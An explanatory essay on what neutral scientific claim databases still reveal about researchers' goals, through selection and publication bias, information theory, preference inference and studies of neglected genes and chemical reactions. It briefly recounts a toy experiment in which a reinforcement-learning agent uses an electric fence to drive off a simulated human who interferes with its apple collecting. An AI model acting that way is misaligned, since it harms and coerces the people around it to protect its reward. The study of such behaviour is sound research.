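# What neutral scientific claim databases still reveal about researchers' intentions

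## What neutral claim extraction removes from a paper and what it keeps

Neutral extraction turns a scientific paper into structured factual claims and leaves out its wording, emphasis and argument. A claim database collects these claims and may group them by source paper or pool them without any source. Its contents depend on people's decisions, even though it looks like a plain record of facts such as melting points and drug effects. Researchers decided which compounds to melt and which drugs to test, and then researchers and journal editors decided which results to print. How much do those decisions reveal about what the researchers wanted?

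*Project Alexandria* (Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues, 2025) argues for such databases so that researchers and language models can use findings now restricted by paywalls and copyright. The databases are also attractive for AI safety, because an AI system that learns science from bare claims might not learn to model the people who did it.

Consider the abstract of an invented trial of an invented migraine drug, belcitran:

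> Migraine is a devastating condition, and patients urgently need better options. Encouraged by our earlier work, we set out to show that belcitran can meet that need. In this rigorous 12-week trial, 412 adults took either belcitran 80 mg or ordanil 20 mg daily. Belcitran achieved an impressive reduction in monthly migraine days (4.1 fewer days, against 3.2 with ordanil; P = 0.01), and 47% of patients halved their migraine days, against 36%. Tolerability was excellent, with 6% stopping treatment because of side effects, against 9%. Belcitran may well become a first choice for prevention.

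A neutral extractor would reduce it to something like this:

| Treatment | Comparator | Outcome over 12 weeks, 412 adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| belcitran 80 mg daily | ordanil 20 mg daily | reduction in monthly migraine days | 4.1 against 3.2 (P = 0.01) |
| belcitran 80 mg daily | ordanil 20 mg daily | patients who halved their migraine days | 47% against 36% |
| belcitran 80 mg daily | ordanil 20 mg daily | patients who stopped because of side effects | 6% against 9% |

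The table omits the paper's praise ("rigorous", "impressive", "excellent") and the hedge in "may well become". It also omits the team's motive, which was to show belcitran in a good light.

Now suppose that doctors normally prescribe ordanil at 40 mg. In that case, someone chose to give it at half the usual dose, and that dose appears, accurately, in all three rows. Someone also chose to compare against ordanil rather than a stronger drug, to run the trial for twelve weeks rather than a year, and to count migraine days rather than measure the pain of each attack. Rewording the claims cannot remove these choices, because they are part of what the claims state.

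*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints a breast cancer abstract beside a version that earlier researchers had edited by hand to remove spin (reporting that overstates a treatment's benefits). The original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator. The edited version concluded that it was not more effective, based on the same hazard ratio of 0.92 and P value of .43. The editors also added the death rates and the time until treatment failed, neither of which the original abstract had mentioned. An extractor working from the original abstract alone could have dropped the flattering conclusion, but it could not have added those missing results.

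### How a real pipeline works

The idea of the neutral claim predates the language models that now extract such claims. Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications*, proposed writing each scientific result as one English sentence that is atomic (a single thought), independent (no "this effect" or "we"), declarative (something that could be true or false) and absolute (no "probably" or "evaluation showed that"). They wanted any uncertainty kept in a separate provenance record, next to the information about who made the claim. In their scheme, the sentence itself belongs to nobody and exists whether or not anyone has ever stated it.

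Getting a machine to write such sentences proved hard. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* that an early rule-based extractor succeeded in only 29% of cases. Language models do much better, but according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), they still make mistakes with complex tables, figures and conditions that a paper leaves implicit.

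Project Alexandria calls its records Knowledge Units, and the procedure is simple enough to follow in full. Software first splits the paper into paragraphs of roughly 200 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A language model then takes one paragraph at a time, with a few worked examples in its prompt, and fills in a record of three kinds of content:

- entities, the things that the paragraph is about, such as belcitran;
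- attributes, the facts about one entity, such as a daily dose of 80 mg;
- relationships, the links between entities, such as "compared with ordanil".

Schuhmann and colleagues instruct the model not to copy the original wording. For longer documents, they also give it the previous ten units so that it uses consistent names. Each unit also includes a short summary of the context and a list of numerical fingerprints of the source sentences. They chose to work paragraph by paragraph as a compromise, because working sentence by sentence scatters the knowledge and a model given a whole paper at once misses facts.

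To measure how much factual knowledge survives, the project's researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, write three multiple-choice questions on each of 4,000 abstracts from biology, physics, mathematics and computer science. Language models then answered the questions with no text, with the original abstract, and with only the Knowledge Units. On the biomedical abstracts, in the run with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the scores were 42% with no text, 97% with the abstract and 93% with the units. The project bases its headline figure, that the units keep about 95% of the factual knowledge, on results like these.

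The 95% figure describes abstracts and the better extractors. A model gets 42% right from background knowledge and luck, without reading anything, so a fairer measure is how much of the gap between 42% and 97% the units close. Units from Gemini 1.5 Flash close about 93% of it. Units from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 86% and closed only 79%. Full papers are harder. On long medical papers, the Gemini 1.5 Flash units scored 82%, compared with 94% for the original text and 47% for no text, which closes about 74% of the gap.

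In a separate check for copied text, the team compared runs of five consecutive words in the abstracts and the units. The average overlap was about 1% for one model and 3% for another. So there is decent evidence that extraction keeps most of the facts and removes most of the original wording.

Neither test measures whether the units still carry traces of the authors. Testing that would mean hiding the source and asking a model to guess the laboratory, the funder or the next experiment. Schuhmann and colleagues had no reason to try this, since their problem was copyright. If anything, their test rewards keeping researchers' names, because one of the sample questions asks which earlier researchers' algorithms a mathematics paper connects to, and a unit without those names would score lower.

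### Why "perfectly neutral" is an idealisation

Real units are much less neutral than the belcitran table. The example in the Alexandria appendix, taken from a graph theory paper, opens with the two authors' names, universities and e-mail addresses. Its context summary also keeps a small piece of praise, calling their algorithm "novel".

Later systems keep such material on purpose. *OSSAS (OPEN SOURCE SUMMARIES AT SCALE)* (Schuhmann, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to Alexandria, is designed for about 100 million papers and has required fields for authors, research context, hypotheses and "core novelty"; conversion into Knowledge Units is to come later. The schema in *Agents-K1* (2026) includes entities for a paper's motivations. Motive can also get in without a dedicated field, because a sentence such as "Patients need better migraine drugs" is a claim that somebody could check.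 In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) extract claims paragraph by paragraph under strict rules, including that each claim be atomic, faithful to the source and checkable. They note that introductions yield "motivational and background claims".

The extractor can also add bias. The prompt in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) requests the "technically important" units of a paper, so a language model has to judge what is important. Models also tend to broaden claims when they condense them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with their originals and looked for shifts such as "patients in this trial improved" becoming "the drug helps patients". ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models did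 so far less often. Prompting the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. A structured record with a field for sample size would presumably hold up better than these summaries, but an extractor that removes qualifiers to make claims neutral risks broadening them too.

Spin can also survive extraction. Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the cancer abstracts with and without spin, and spin raised every model's rating of the treatment's benefit by more than it had raised human experts' ratings. The models' plain-language summaries also repeated the spin. The models were from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, and prompts that warned about spin could reduce the effect.

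This section assumes a perfect extractor, one that adds nothing and loses no claim. This assumption favors the view that neutral data will hide the researchers. Engineers can delete traces of them such as e-mail addresses and the word "novel". But any trace that survives perfect extraction is in the claims themselves, so a better extractor would not remove it.

### The choices that remain

Selection is any process that decides which possible claims end up in the database. Three kinds of choice do most of the selecting.

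Researchers choose what to test. Because somebody paid for a trial of belcitran and not of a cheap generic drug, the database will have rows for belcitran and none for the generic. Such choices are easy to see in very plain data. Sternfeld and colleagues used a pipeline they call "unbiased" to reduce 278,625 computer science and machine learning preprints to subject–predicate–object triples. They then used the triples to track which technologies were converging, which amounts to tracking what researchers had decided to combine.

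Researchers and journals choose what to publish, and publication bias occurs when that choice depends on a study's result. If belcitran had lost to ordanil, the trial might have gone unpublished and left no rows in the database.

Researchers also choose the rival treatment, the dose and which outcomes to report. Selective reporting means running several analyses or measuring several outcomes and publishing only some of them. The belcitran team may also have measured pain, found no difference and left it out, and the three rows would look the same. Medicine commonly distinguishes between missing studies and missing outcomes within a study; *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* calls the first study publication bias and the second outcome reporting bias.

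In antidepressant trials, most of the distortion comes from choices of this kind rather than from wording. Drug companies must register the trials they intend to use for approval with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so outsiders can look up the ones that went badly. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) followed 105 of these trials, 52 of which the FDA had judged negative or questionable. Companies never published 27 of those 52. Another ten appeared positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones. The remaining 15 were published as negative, but 11 of those articles put at least a mildly favourable gloss on the result. Neutral extraction would remove that gloss. For the 37 trials that were unpublished or made to look positive, even a perfect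 extractor would find either nothing or an apparent success.

### Incentives, intentions and four levels of inference

Before inferring a motive from such a pattern, we need to distinguish incentives from intentions. An incentive is a reward or penalty in a researcher's surroundings that makes some choices benefit them more than others. An intention is the goal that explains a particular person's or group's choice and predicts what they would do in other circumstances. Belcitran's manufacturer has an incentive to test against a weak dose of ordanil, since a win sells more belcitran. But that doesn't show that anyone intended an easy comparison. An ethics committee may have worried about ordanil's side effects at 40 mg, or the team may have copied the dose from an older trial without much thought.

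De Vries and colleagues report that 13 of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health remained unpublished, and that these had markedly smaller effects than the rest. This gap in the record looks much like the one drug companies leave, but psychotherapy research has no drug company behind it with profits to protect. A reader who inferred from the gap alone that the psychotherapy researchers were protecting sales would be wrong.

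What a claim database reveals therefore depends on how much one tries to infer from it. We can distinguish four levels of inference, using belcitran and its rivals as an example.

1. Detecting selection. Across a pooled database of migraine trials, P values crowd just below 0.05 and hardly any fall just above it. Some filter has been at work, though nobody can yet say whose.
2. Predicting researchers' choices. A model trained on past trials guesses that the next new migraine drug will face ordanil at 20 mg for twelve weeks. It may be right simply because most earlier trials did that, with no notion of why.
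3. Attributing claims to a person, group or funder. Given one anonymous row, a model assigns it to belcitran's manufacturer because no other company uses the 20 mg comparison. A habit is enough to identify the company, much as handwriting identifies a writer.
4. Representing the goal behind the choices. A model has picked up that the manufacturer wants belcitran to win, and applies this to a situation that is missing from its data. Suppose that the manufacturer buys the rights to ordanil and now profits from both drugs. A model that had only learned the habit would go on predicting 20 mg, while one that represented the goal would expect the soft comparison to disappear. A representation of this sort is a human model, meaning a representation inside an AI system of how people think, choose or judge.

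## How a choice of true claims carries information about goals

A model can infer a researcher's goal from a claim database only if the database contains information about that goal. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, can be used to check whether it does, even when every claim is true and the extractor is perfect.

Let G be a research team's goal, S the claims the team selected for its paper, and T the paper's full text. For simplicity, suppose G is either to promote belcitran or to find the best migraine drug, and an outsider doesn't know which. A perfect extractor can recover S from T, so anyone who has the text also has the claims.

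The mutual information between G and T, written I(G;T), is how much reading the text reduces an outsider's uncertainty about the goal, averaged over the papers they might read. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. It is zero if the text doesn't help readers guess the goal, and equals all their initial uncertainty if the text always reveals the goal. The conditional version, I(G;T|S), is how much the text reduces the remaining uncertainty of a reader who already knows the claims.

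### Splitting the information in two

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves a chain rule for mutual information: the information in two sources together equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds to it. For claims and text, this gives

I(G; S and T) = I(G;S) + I(G;T|S)

Since anyone holding the text can work out the claims, having both is no better than having the text alone. The left-hand side is therefore just I(G;T):

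I(G;T) = I(G;S) + I(G;T|S)

We call I(G;S) the selection term and I(G;T|S) the wording term, where "wording" also covers emphasis and argument. In the belcitran abstract, the phrase "we set out to show that belcitran can meet that need" contributes to the wording term, because it reveals the goal even to someone who already has the three extracted rows. The half dose of ordanil contributes to the selection term. Perfect extraction keeps S and discards the rest of T, so it removes the wording term and leaves the selection term unchanged.

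Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent, so the selection term disappears only if the team would have been just as likely to produce the same claims whatever its goal. For example, if a regulator dictated the rival drug, the dose, the length of the trial and the outcomes, and made the team publish all of the outcomes, a team promoting belcitran and a team looking for the best drug would produce the same rows. Similarly, a chemist who measures the melting point of every compound in a catalogue, in order, reveals little about what she hopes to make, although the choice of catalogue may reveal something.

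The selection term also depends on how much goals vary, because it can't exceed the outsider's initial uncertainty about G. If every team in a field wants to promote its own drug, the outsider has nothing left to learn about G, and the term is zero however lopsided the trials are. Mutual information therefore can't be used to detect a motive that everyone shares.

A related result, the data processing inequality, covers imperfect extractors. Tulsiani shows that nothing computed from a text can contain more information about G than the text itself. The two amounts are equal when the processed version is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything relevant to G. If a paper's wording added nothing about the authors' goal, the bare claims would be a sufficient statistic, and neutral extraction would hide nothing about that goal.

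### Five trials of one drug

Suppose one team has run five trials of belcitran, each against a rival drug. Some rivals are weak, either because they are poor drugs or because the team gave them at too low a dose. A team that wants to promote belcitran picks a weak rival with probability 0.6, compared with 0.2 for a team that wants to find the best drug. Before looking at the trials, an outsider puts the odds at 1 to 4 that the team wants to promote belcitran rather than find the best drug. The outsider then finds that four of the five trials used a weak rival.

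Using Bayes' rule, the outsider multiplies the odds of promotion by how much better promotion explains each observation. Each weak rival multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the one strong rival multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The combined factor is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 40.5, so odds of 1 to 4 become 40.5 to 4, or about 10 to 1 in favour of promotion. The outsider's probability for promotion rises from 20% to 91%.

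Every number in the five trials could be correct. The only evidence about the team's goal is what they chose to compare belcitran with.

Other records would have led elsewhere:

| Trials with a weak rival, out of five | Probability that the goal is promotion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 98% |

Averaging over these records gives the selection term. The outsider starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the goal. One trial removes 0.08 bits on average, and five trials remove 0.32, a little under half. Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, implies that with the remaining 0.40 bits of uncertainty, nobody can guess the goals of such teams with an error rate below about 8%. In this example, the best possible guesser is wrong 11% of the time, compared with 20% for someone who ignores the trials and always guesses "find the best drug". A record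 of four weak rivals is strong evidence about a team's goal, but most teams' records are weaker evidence.

The figure of 10 to 1 depends on the five choices being separate decisions. If the team wrote one protocol and reused it for all four weak comparisons, those four trials reflect only one decision, and the multiplier falls from 40.5 to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The probability of promotion is then 27%, only slightly above the outsider's starting estimate. The example also allows only two goals, and if it included more, several might explain the same record equally well. The rates of 0.6 and 0.2 are invented, and a real outsider would have to get them from data on how sponsors choose their comparators.

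### When the claims lose their paper identifiers

The outsider could multiply the evidence from the five trials because the database showed that they all came from one team. A pooled database drops that information, which makes individual goals harder to infer. A single anonymous row with a weak rival raises the outsider's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. The other rows don't help much because nobody knows which ones came from the same team.

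Pooled claims can still reveal the mix of goals across the field. Suppose that one team in five is promoting a drug, and that promoters use a weak rival 60% of the time while other teams do so 20% of the time. Weak rivals then appear in 28% of the rows (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2). Someone who knows the two rates can work backwards from 28% to find that a fifth of the teams are promoters. Without those rates, they can't infer the share of promoters, because 28% would fit equally well with a field where every team uses a weak rival 28% of the time for reasons unrelated to its goal.

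Grouping observations can reveal much more than examining each one alone. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) studied populations in which each member has a hidden tendency and we see only a few observations of each. They give the example of a large collection of coins, each flipped twice. If half the coins show one head and one tail, a quarter show two heads and a quarter show two tails, then nearly all the coins must be fair, because differently biased coins would produce more matching pairs. Two flips of a single coin would not be enough to show that it was fair.

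The same reasoning applies to trials. If every team used weak rivals 28% of the time, 7.8% of teams would use them in both of two trials. If one team in five is a promoter and the overall rate is still 28%, that share rises to 10.4%. The excess shows that teams differ, though the goal of any particular team remains uncertain.

Tian and colleagues prove that *t* observations of each member reveal only the first *t* moments of the population. The first moment is the average tendency, the second reflects how spread out the tendencies are, and later ones describe the shape in more detail. With one observation each, as in a pooled database, only the average is available. Given a large enough population, their method recovers the whole distribution of tendencies with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. If each member's own rate is tallied instead, the error shrinks much more slowly, in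 proportion to 1/√*t*.

The number of claims per paper needed to recover both the mix of goals and the behaviour that goes with each depends on how many goals there are. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves a general result for data from *m* hidden sources, where observations arrive in groups and each group comes from a single source. Without any assumptions about what the sources look like, 2*m* − 1 observations per group are always enough, and for some mixtures 2*m* − 2 are not. If each paper's claims reflect a single goal, guaranteeing recovery therefore takes three claims per paper for two goals and nine for five.

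Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, show that fewer observations per group are needed when the sources' patterns are distinct enough. If every set of *k* patterns is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, then (2*m* − 1)/(*k* − 1) observations per group are sufficient. With five goals (*m* = 5) and *k* = 4, that reduces the number of claims needed per group from nine to three. A pooled database corresponds to a group size of one, which *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) identifies as the ordinary mixture model with no grouping. In that case, an analyst has to assume something about the patterns in advance.

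These theorems make the analyst's task easier than it would be with real papers, because they assume that a paper's claims are independent draws once the goal is fixed and that the supply of papers is unlimited. The three belcitran rows, for example, all reflect one choice of dose, so they provide only one observation about that choice. The theorems also only sort papers by patterns of behaviour, without establishing which pattern should be labelled "promotion".

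Pooling can also destroy information that no single claim contains. Suppose a trial's registration names pain as the main outcome, but the published paper reports migraine days instead. Neither claim is remarkable alone, and only someone who can put the two together sees that the team switched. Tulsiani gives a mathematical version with two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ. One toss alone gives no information about the other, but once we know whether they differ, one toss determines the other.

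Deleting the identifiers may not fully hide which claims came from the same source. All three belcitran rows mention 412 adults and 12 weeks, so anyone can regroup them. The drug's name then links them to the team's other trials.

### Inferring preferences from what people leave behind

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) asked what a robot could infer about a person's preferences from a single snapshot of a room she has been moving around in. They started from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A claim database is a snapshot of this kind, since it contains the results of many decisions but no record of anyone making them.

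One of their test environments is a simulated room, laid out as a grid, with a breakable vase in the middle. A person called Alice has walked across the room to a door. A robot then arrives with instructions to go to a purple door, and the instructions don't mention the vase. The robot sees the room as it is now, including the unbroken vase, but it didn't see Alice walk.

The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It describes the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and looks for weights that capture how much Alice likes or dislikes each one. The search runs as follows:

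1. Start with some guess at the weights.
2. Work out how Alice would behave if those were her preferences, assuming that she usually picks the better action but sometimes doesn't.
3. Go through every past that could have led to the room as it is now, and add up the probabilities of those pasts. The total is the probability of the observed room under the current weights.
4. Adjust the weights to make the observed room more probable, giving more influence to the pasts that are more likely given the room, and return to step 2.

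RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight because Alice would probably have walked straight through the vase if she hadn't minded breaking it. A robot that followed only its instructions broke the vase, while one that also used the inferred weights went around it. The algorithm also gave carpets a small positive weight, but only because most of Alice's plausible routes crossed one. Shah and colleagues describe this as overfitting. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a team cares about running twelve-week trials just because its trials tend to last that long.

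In another version of the room, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her door. RLSP then gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way. Given what the robot knew, this was reasonable, because an intact vase is evidence of care only if Alice had a real chance of breaking it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes that would have gone through the vase, and it left the vase intact. Similarly, the absence of a trial against a strong rival is evidence about a team's goal only if the team could have run one.

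Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm hand-picked features and full knowledge of how the simulated room worked, assumptions they call unrealistic. Without such knowledge, they say, it is hard to tell whether a person caused some feature of the room. Identifying what a person caused is even harder with scientific claims. Belcitran's lead of 0.9 migraine days over ordanil depends partly on the drug's chemistry and partly on someone's decision to halve the ordanil dose, and the database row doesn't separate the two effects.

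### A selection as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, generalize this reasoning. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, often one that nobody wrote down. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it running, and evidently preferred not to. Someone who tells a robot "Do not go into the water" could have told it to stay still, so the instruction must mean something else, even though a robot that never moves would technically obey it.

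To use the method, one has to specify two things. One is the set of options. The other is a grounding function, which translates each option into outcomes that can be better or worse for the person. For a belcitran trial, the options are the possible rival drugs and doses, and the grounding function would map each of them to its likely consequences, such as a win that boosts sales or a reliable answer about which drug works better. Jeon and colleagues then assume that people choose better options more often, according to a standard formula:

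P(choice | goal, options) = exp(β × value of the choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here "value" means how well an option serves the goal, and β measures how consistently the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the person almost always takes the best option. Bayes' rule then uses the observed choice to judge which goal is likely, as in the five trials. The probabilities in that example fit the formula. With two options and β set to 1, a promoter who picks the weak rival 60% of the time values it about 0.4 units above the strong one. A team looking for the best drug picks the weak rival 20% of the time, so it values that rival about 1.4 units below the strong one.

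The formalism also covers Shah and colleagues' snapshot, by treating the current state of the room as a choice from all the states that Alice could have brought about. It covers choices between kinds of choice too, which Jeon and colleagues call "meta-choice". Their example is a person who could correct a robot or talk to it but switches it off instead. For a drug company, the equivalent might be running a sixth trial against a weak rival instead of spending the money on a study of long-term side effects.

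### The options not taken

The sum at the bottom of the formula runs over all the options, including those that the person rejected. A claim database records only the choices that people made, so information about the rejected options has to come from another source. Suppose that the makers of the strong migraine drugs refused to supply them for four of the five belcitran trials. The team then had to use a weak rival in those four trials whatever its goal, so they reveal nothing about that goal. The only evidence is the fifth trial, in which the team had a choice and picked a strong rival. The odds of promotion fall from 1:4 to 1:8. The outsider, who was fairly sure from the same five rows that the team was promoting its drug, is now fairly sure that it isn't.

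*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, bigger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

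They then ran simulations in which a person demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava and a robot infers her preferences, sometimes using a wrong list of the routes open to her. The median loss was zero for each class of mistake they tested, because the robot typically still found an equally good plan, but the average losses differed widely. When the list included all of the person's real options plus a better one that she didn't have, the average loss was 0.23 units of reward. When the list included a better option that she didn't have and also left out some of her real ones, the average loss was 2.06, and the worst single case lost almost 25. These averages come from only 24 simulated cases per class, so a few extreme cases have a large effect.

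In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. The person had only bad routes available and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of options happened to contain that route along with several shorter and safer ones that she could not have taken, so it concluded that she preferred long routes through lava. An observer could misread a research team in the same way if the team picked the better of the only two rival drugs it could obtain, both poor, and the observer assumed that every strong drug was available. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards too long a list of options, which avoids the worst errors but would not prevent the peanut mistake.

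A large database can supply some of the missing knowledge. If forty other teams have tested against ordanil at 40 mg, their rows show that trials in general could use the full dose. They don't show whether the belcitran team considered it, could afford it or had permission to use it.

### Information that is present but unused

Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of how goals lead to choices. Real models fall short of that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Mathematically, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

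Their remedy is to measure information relative to a family of predictors, called V. They compare the best prediction of G that any member of V can make without the data to the best that any member can make with it, and take the improvement as the usable information. This equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but it can be far smaller if V is restricted. For instance, a predictor that looks at only one row at a time can't use the fact that four of five trials had weak rivals.

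Usable information also breaks the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the opponent's plans, but it makes the message much more useful to a reader. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning in science, where transforming data can expose structure that a limited observer couldn't reach before. Similarly, neutral extraction of claims from papers can't increase the mutual information with the researchers' goals, but it could make that information easier to use. For example, a database with a column for doses would make it easy to count weak rivals across a thousand papers, without a laborious search through their methods sections. Xu and colleagues did not test anything like this, so it remains a conjecture for claim databases.

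Even a model that could use information about goals may have no reason to. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained AI agents to collect apples for points in a simple game. If an agent took too many, a simulated human became angry and started taking them away. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but it lost points while the fence was running, so it benefited from knowing when the human was about to become angry. Wichers then trained a classifier to tell from the agent's internal activations whether the human was content. It scored 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for a classifier that used the raw image of the game.

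Wichers repeated the experiment with agents that lost nothing when the human took apples. The human behaved the same way and the picture contained the same clues, but the score from the agents' activations dropped to 0.79, about the same as the 0.78 from the raw image. These agents seem to have learned nothing extra about the human's mood because it didn't affect their score in the game. This was a toy game with small networks, but the same logic should apply to a model that learns to predict scientific claims. Representing a team's goal helps such a model only where the goal predicts the team's next claim better than the team's habits do.

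## Which hypotheses get tested

If the results in a claim database were hidden, a reader could not tell whether belcitran beat ordanil, but could still see that somebody tested belcitran for migraine and count how many other rows mention it. The team chose that subject before it had any result. People also decide how many papers to write about a particular gene. Counting claims by subject therefore shows where researchers directed their attention, although the count misses work that journals rejected.

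Half of the publications on human protein-coding genes concern about 5% of those genes. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reported in 2014 that more than a third of all human protein-coding genes had almost no literature, and asked whether the neglect came from researchers' social habits or from something unusual about the genes. Later studies suggest that it comes from both.

### Popular genes and ignored ones

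Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to predict how many papers exist on each gene from its physical, chemical and biological properties alone. They collected 430 features per gene, such as its length, how much RNA various tissues make from it, and how strongly its protein repels water. For the 12,948 genes with complete data, they trained a model on 90% of the genes, used it to predict the publication counts of the other 10%, and repeated this with at least 400 random splits. The predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. With just 15 of the features, the correlation was still 0.61.

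Earlier researchers had suspected that each of the 15 features made a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. One is how much of the gene's protein is present in HeLa cells, a human cell line that laboratories commonly grow. A protein that is plentiful there is easier to find than one that a single tissue makes in small amounts. So a good part of which genes get studied follows from convenience, and one can predict it without knowing what researchers wanted.

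Past attention is an even stronger predictor. A gene's publication count up to 2010 correlates at 0.84 with its count for 2011 to 2015. The 16% of genes with at least one paper by 1991 account for 49% of the 2015 literature. Even within families of closely related genes, the first member, such as AKT1, tends to have more papers than the second, such as AKT2. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on each gene's counterparts in laboratory animals, their model's correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.87. Some of that rise is to be expected, because a count of mouse papers also reflects past attention.

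These correlations matter for pooled claim databases because counts by gene remain after paper identifiers are removed. The genes that appeared most in last year's claims can be used to predict quite well which ones will appear in next year's. This is the second level of inference, predicting researchers' choices, and it doesn't require author names, sources or a theory of anyone's goals.

Genome-wide experiments could spread research more evenly across genes, because they measure thousands at once and researchers don't have to pick one in advance. For *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) gathered 909 articles on such experiments. They compared the "hits", meaning genes with a statistically significant change or association, with the genes named in the articles' titles or abstracts.

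| Type of experiment | Articles | Hit genes | Hits named in a title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity (transcriptomics) | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| Proteins that bind to each other | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Switching genes off with CRISPR | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Genetic variants linked to traits | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

In the gene activity experiments, the 18,295 hits had previously been studied about as much as protein-coding genes in general. The 161 that were named in a title or abstract were far better studied. The 692 hits named in later papers citing these experiments were also well studied. The neglected genes therefore drop out between the experiment finding them and the authors finishing the paper. Richardson and colleagues can't say at which step this happens, and they note that an abstract has room for only a few genes.

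A claim database extracted only from abstracts would record the 161 genes and, with them, the preference for familiar genes. If the extractor also read the deposited data tables, the database would record all 18,295 genes, and most of that preference would disappear from the rows taken from those tables, although researchers would still have chosen which tissues and diseases to examine.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a useful test case because the disease had no research history. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that genome-wide experiments had flagged human genes likely to matter in the infection, but that the early literature left out those that had not been popular before the pandemic. Its authors cautioned that follow-up studies might still be on the way.

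### Habit in chemical reaction data

Nobody knows how many papers each gene deserves, so it is hard to show that a skewed count is a mistake. Chemists can get closer to an answer by running neglected experiments. Jia, Lynch and colleagues did this for amine-templated metal oxides, a family of crystals, in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019). Chemists make these crystals by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing organic molecule that helps determine the crystal's structure.

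The standard database of crystal structures contained 5,010 of these compounds, made with 415 different amines. The most popular 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. The database holds only successes, so the team also read unpublished laboratory notebooks. These recorded 557 attempts by three students over three years to make vanadium borates, one group of these compounds. The students ran nearly all the attempts at pH 8, which earlier published work had used.

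To test whether the popular amines are simply better at making crystals, Jia and colleagues picked 55 amines, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 weren't in the database. For each one, a computer generated ten random combinations of pH and amount of amine. These clustered around the usual values but ranged widely, with pH as low as 1. The students who ran the reactions and scored the crystals didn't know which amines were popular.

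At least one of the ten attempts produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). Chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.26). The popular amines therefore had no visible advantage, at least for vanadium borates. The popularity figures come from metal oxides in general, so an amine could in principle be popular because it works well with some other metal.

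The team then tested how these habits affect models trained on the data. They trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, using the same 37 amines in both. They tested the models on 110 new reactions with 11 amines that were in neither training set. The best model trained on human choices predicted success or failure correctly 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the best model trained on random reactions. Always predicting failure would have scored 63%, because 69 of the 110 test reactions failed, so training on human choices helped little here. The model trained on human choices correctly predicted 46% of the successes, compared with 85% for the one trained on random reactions.

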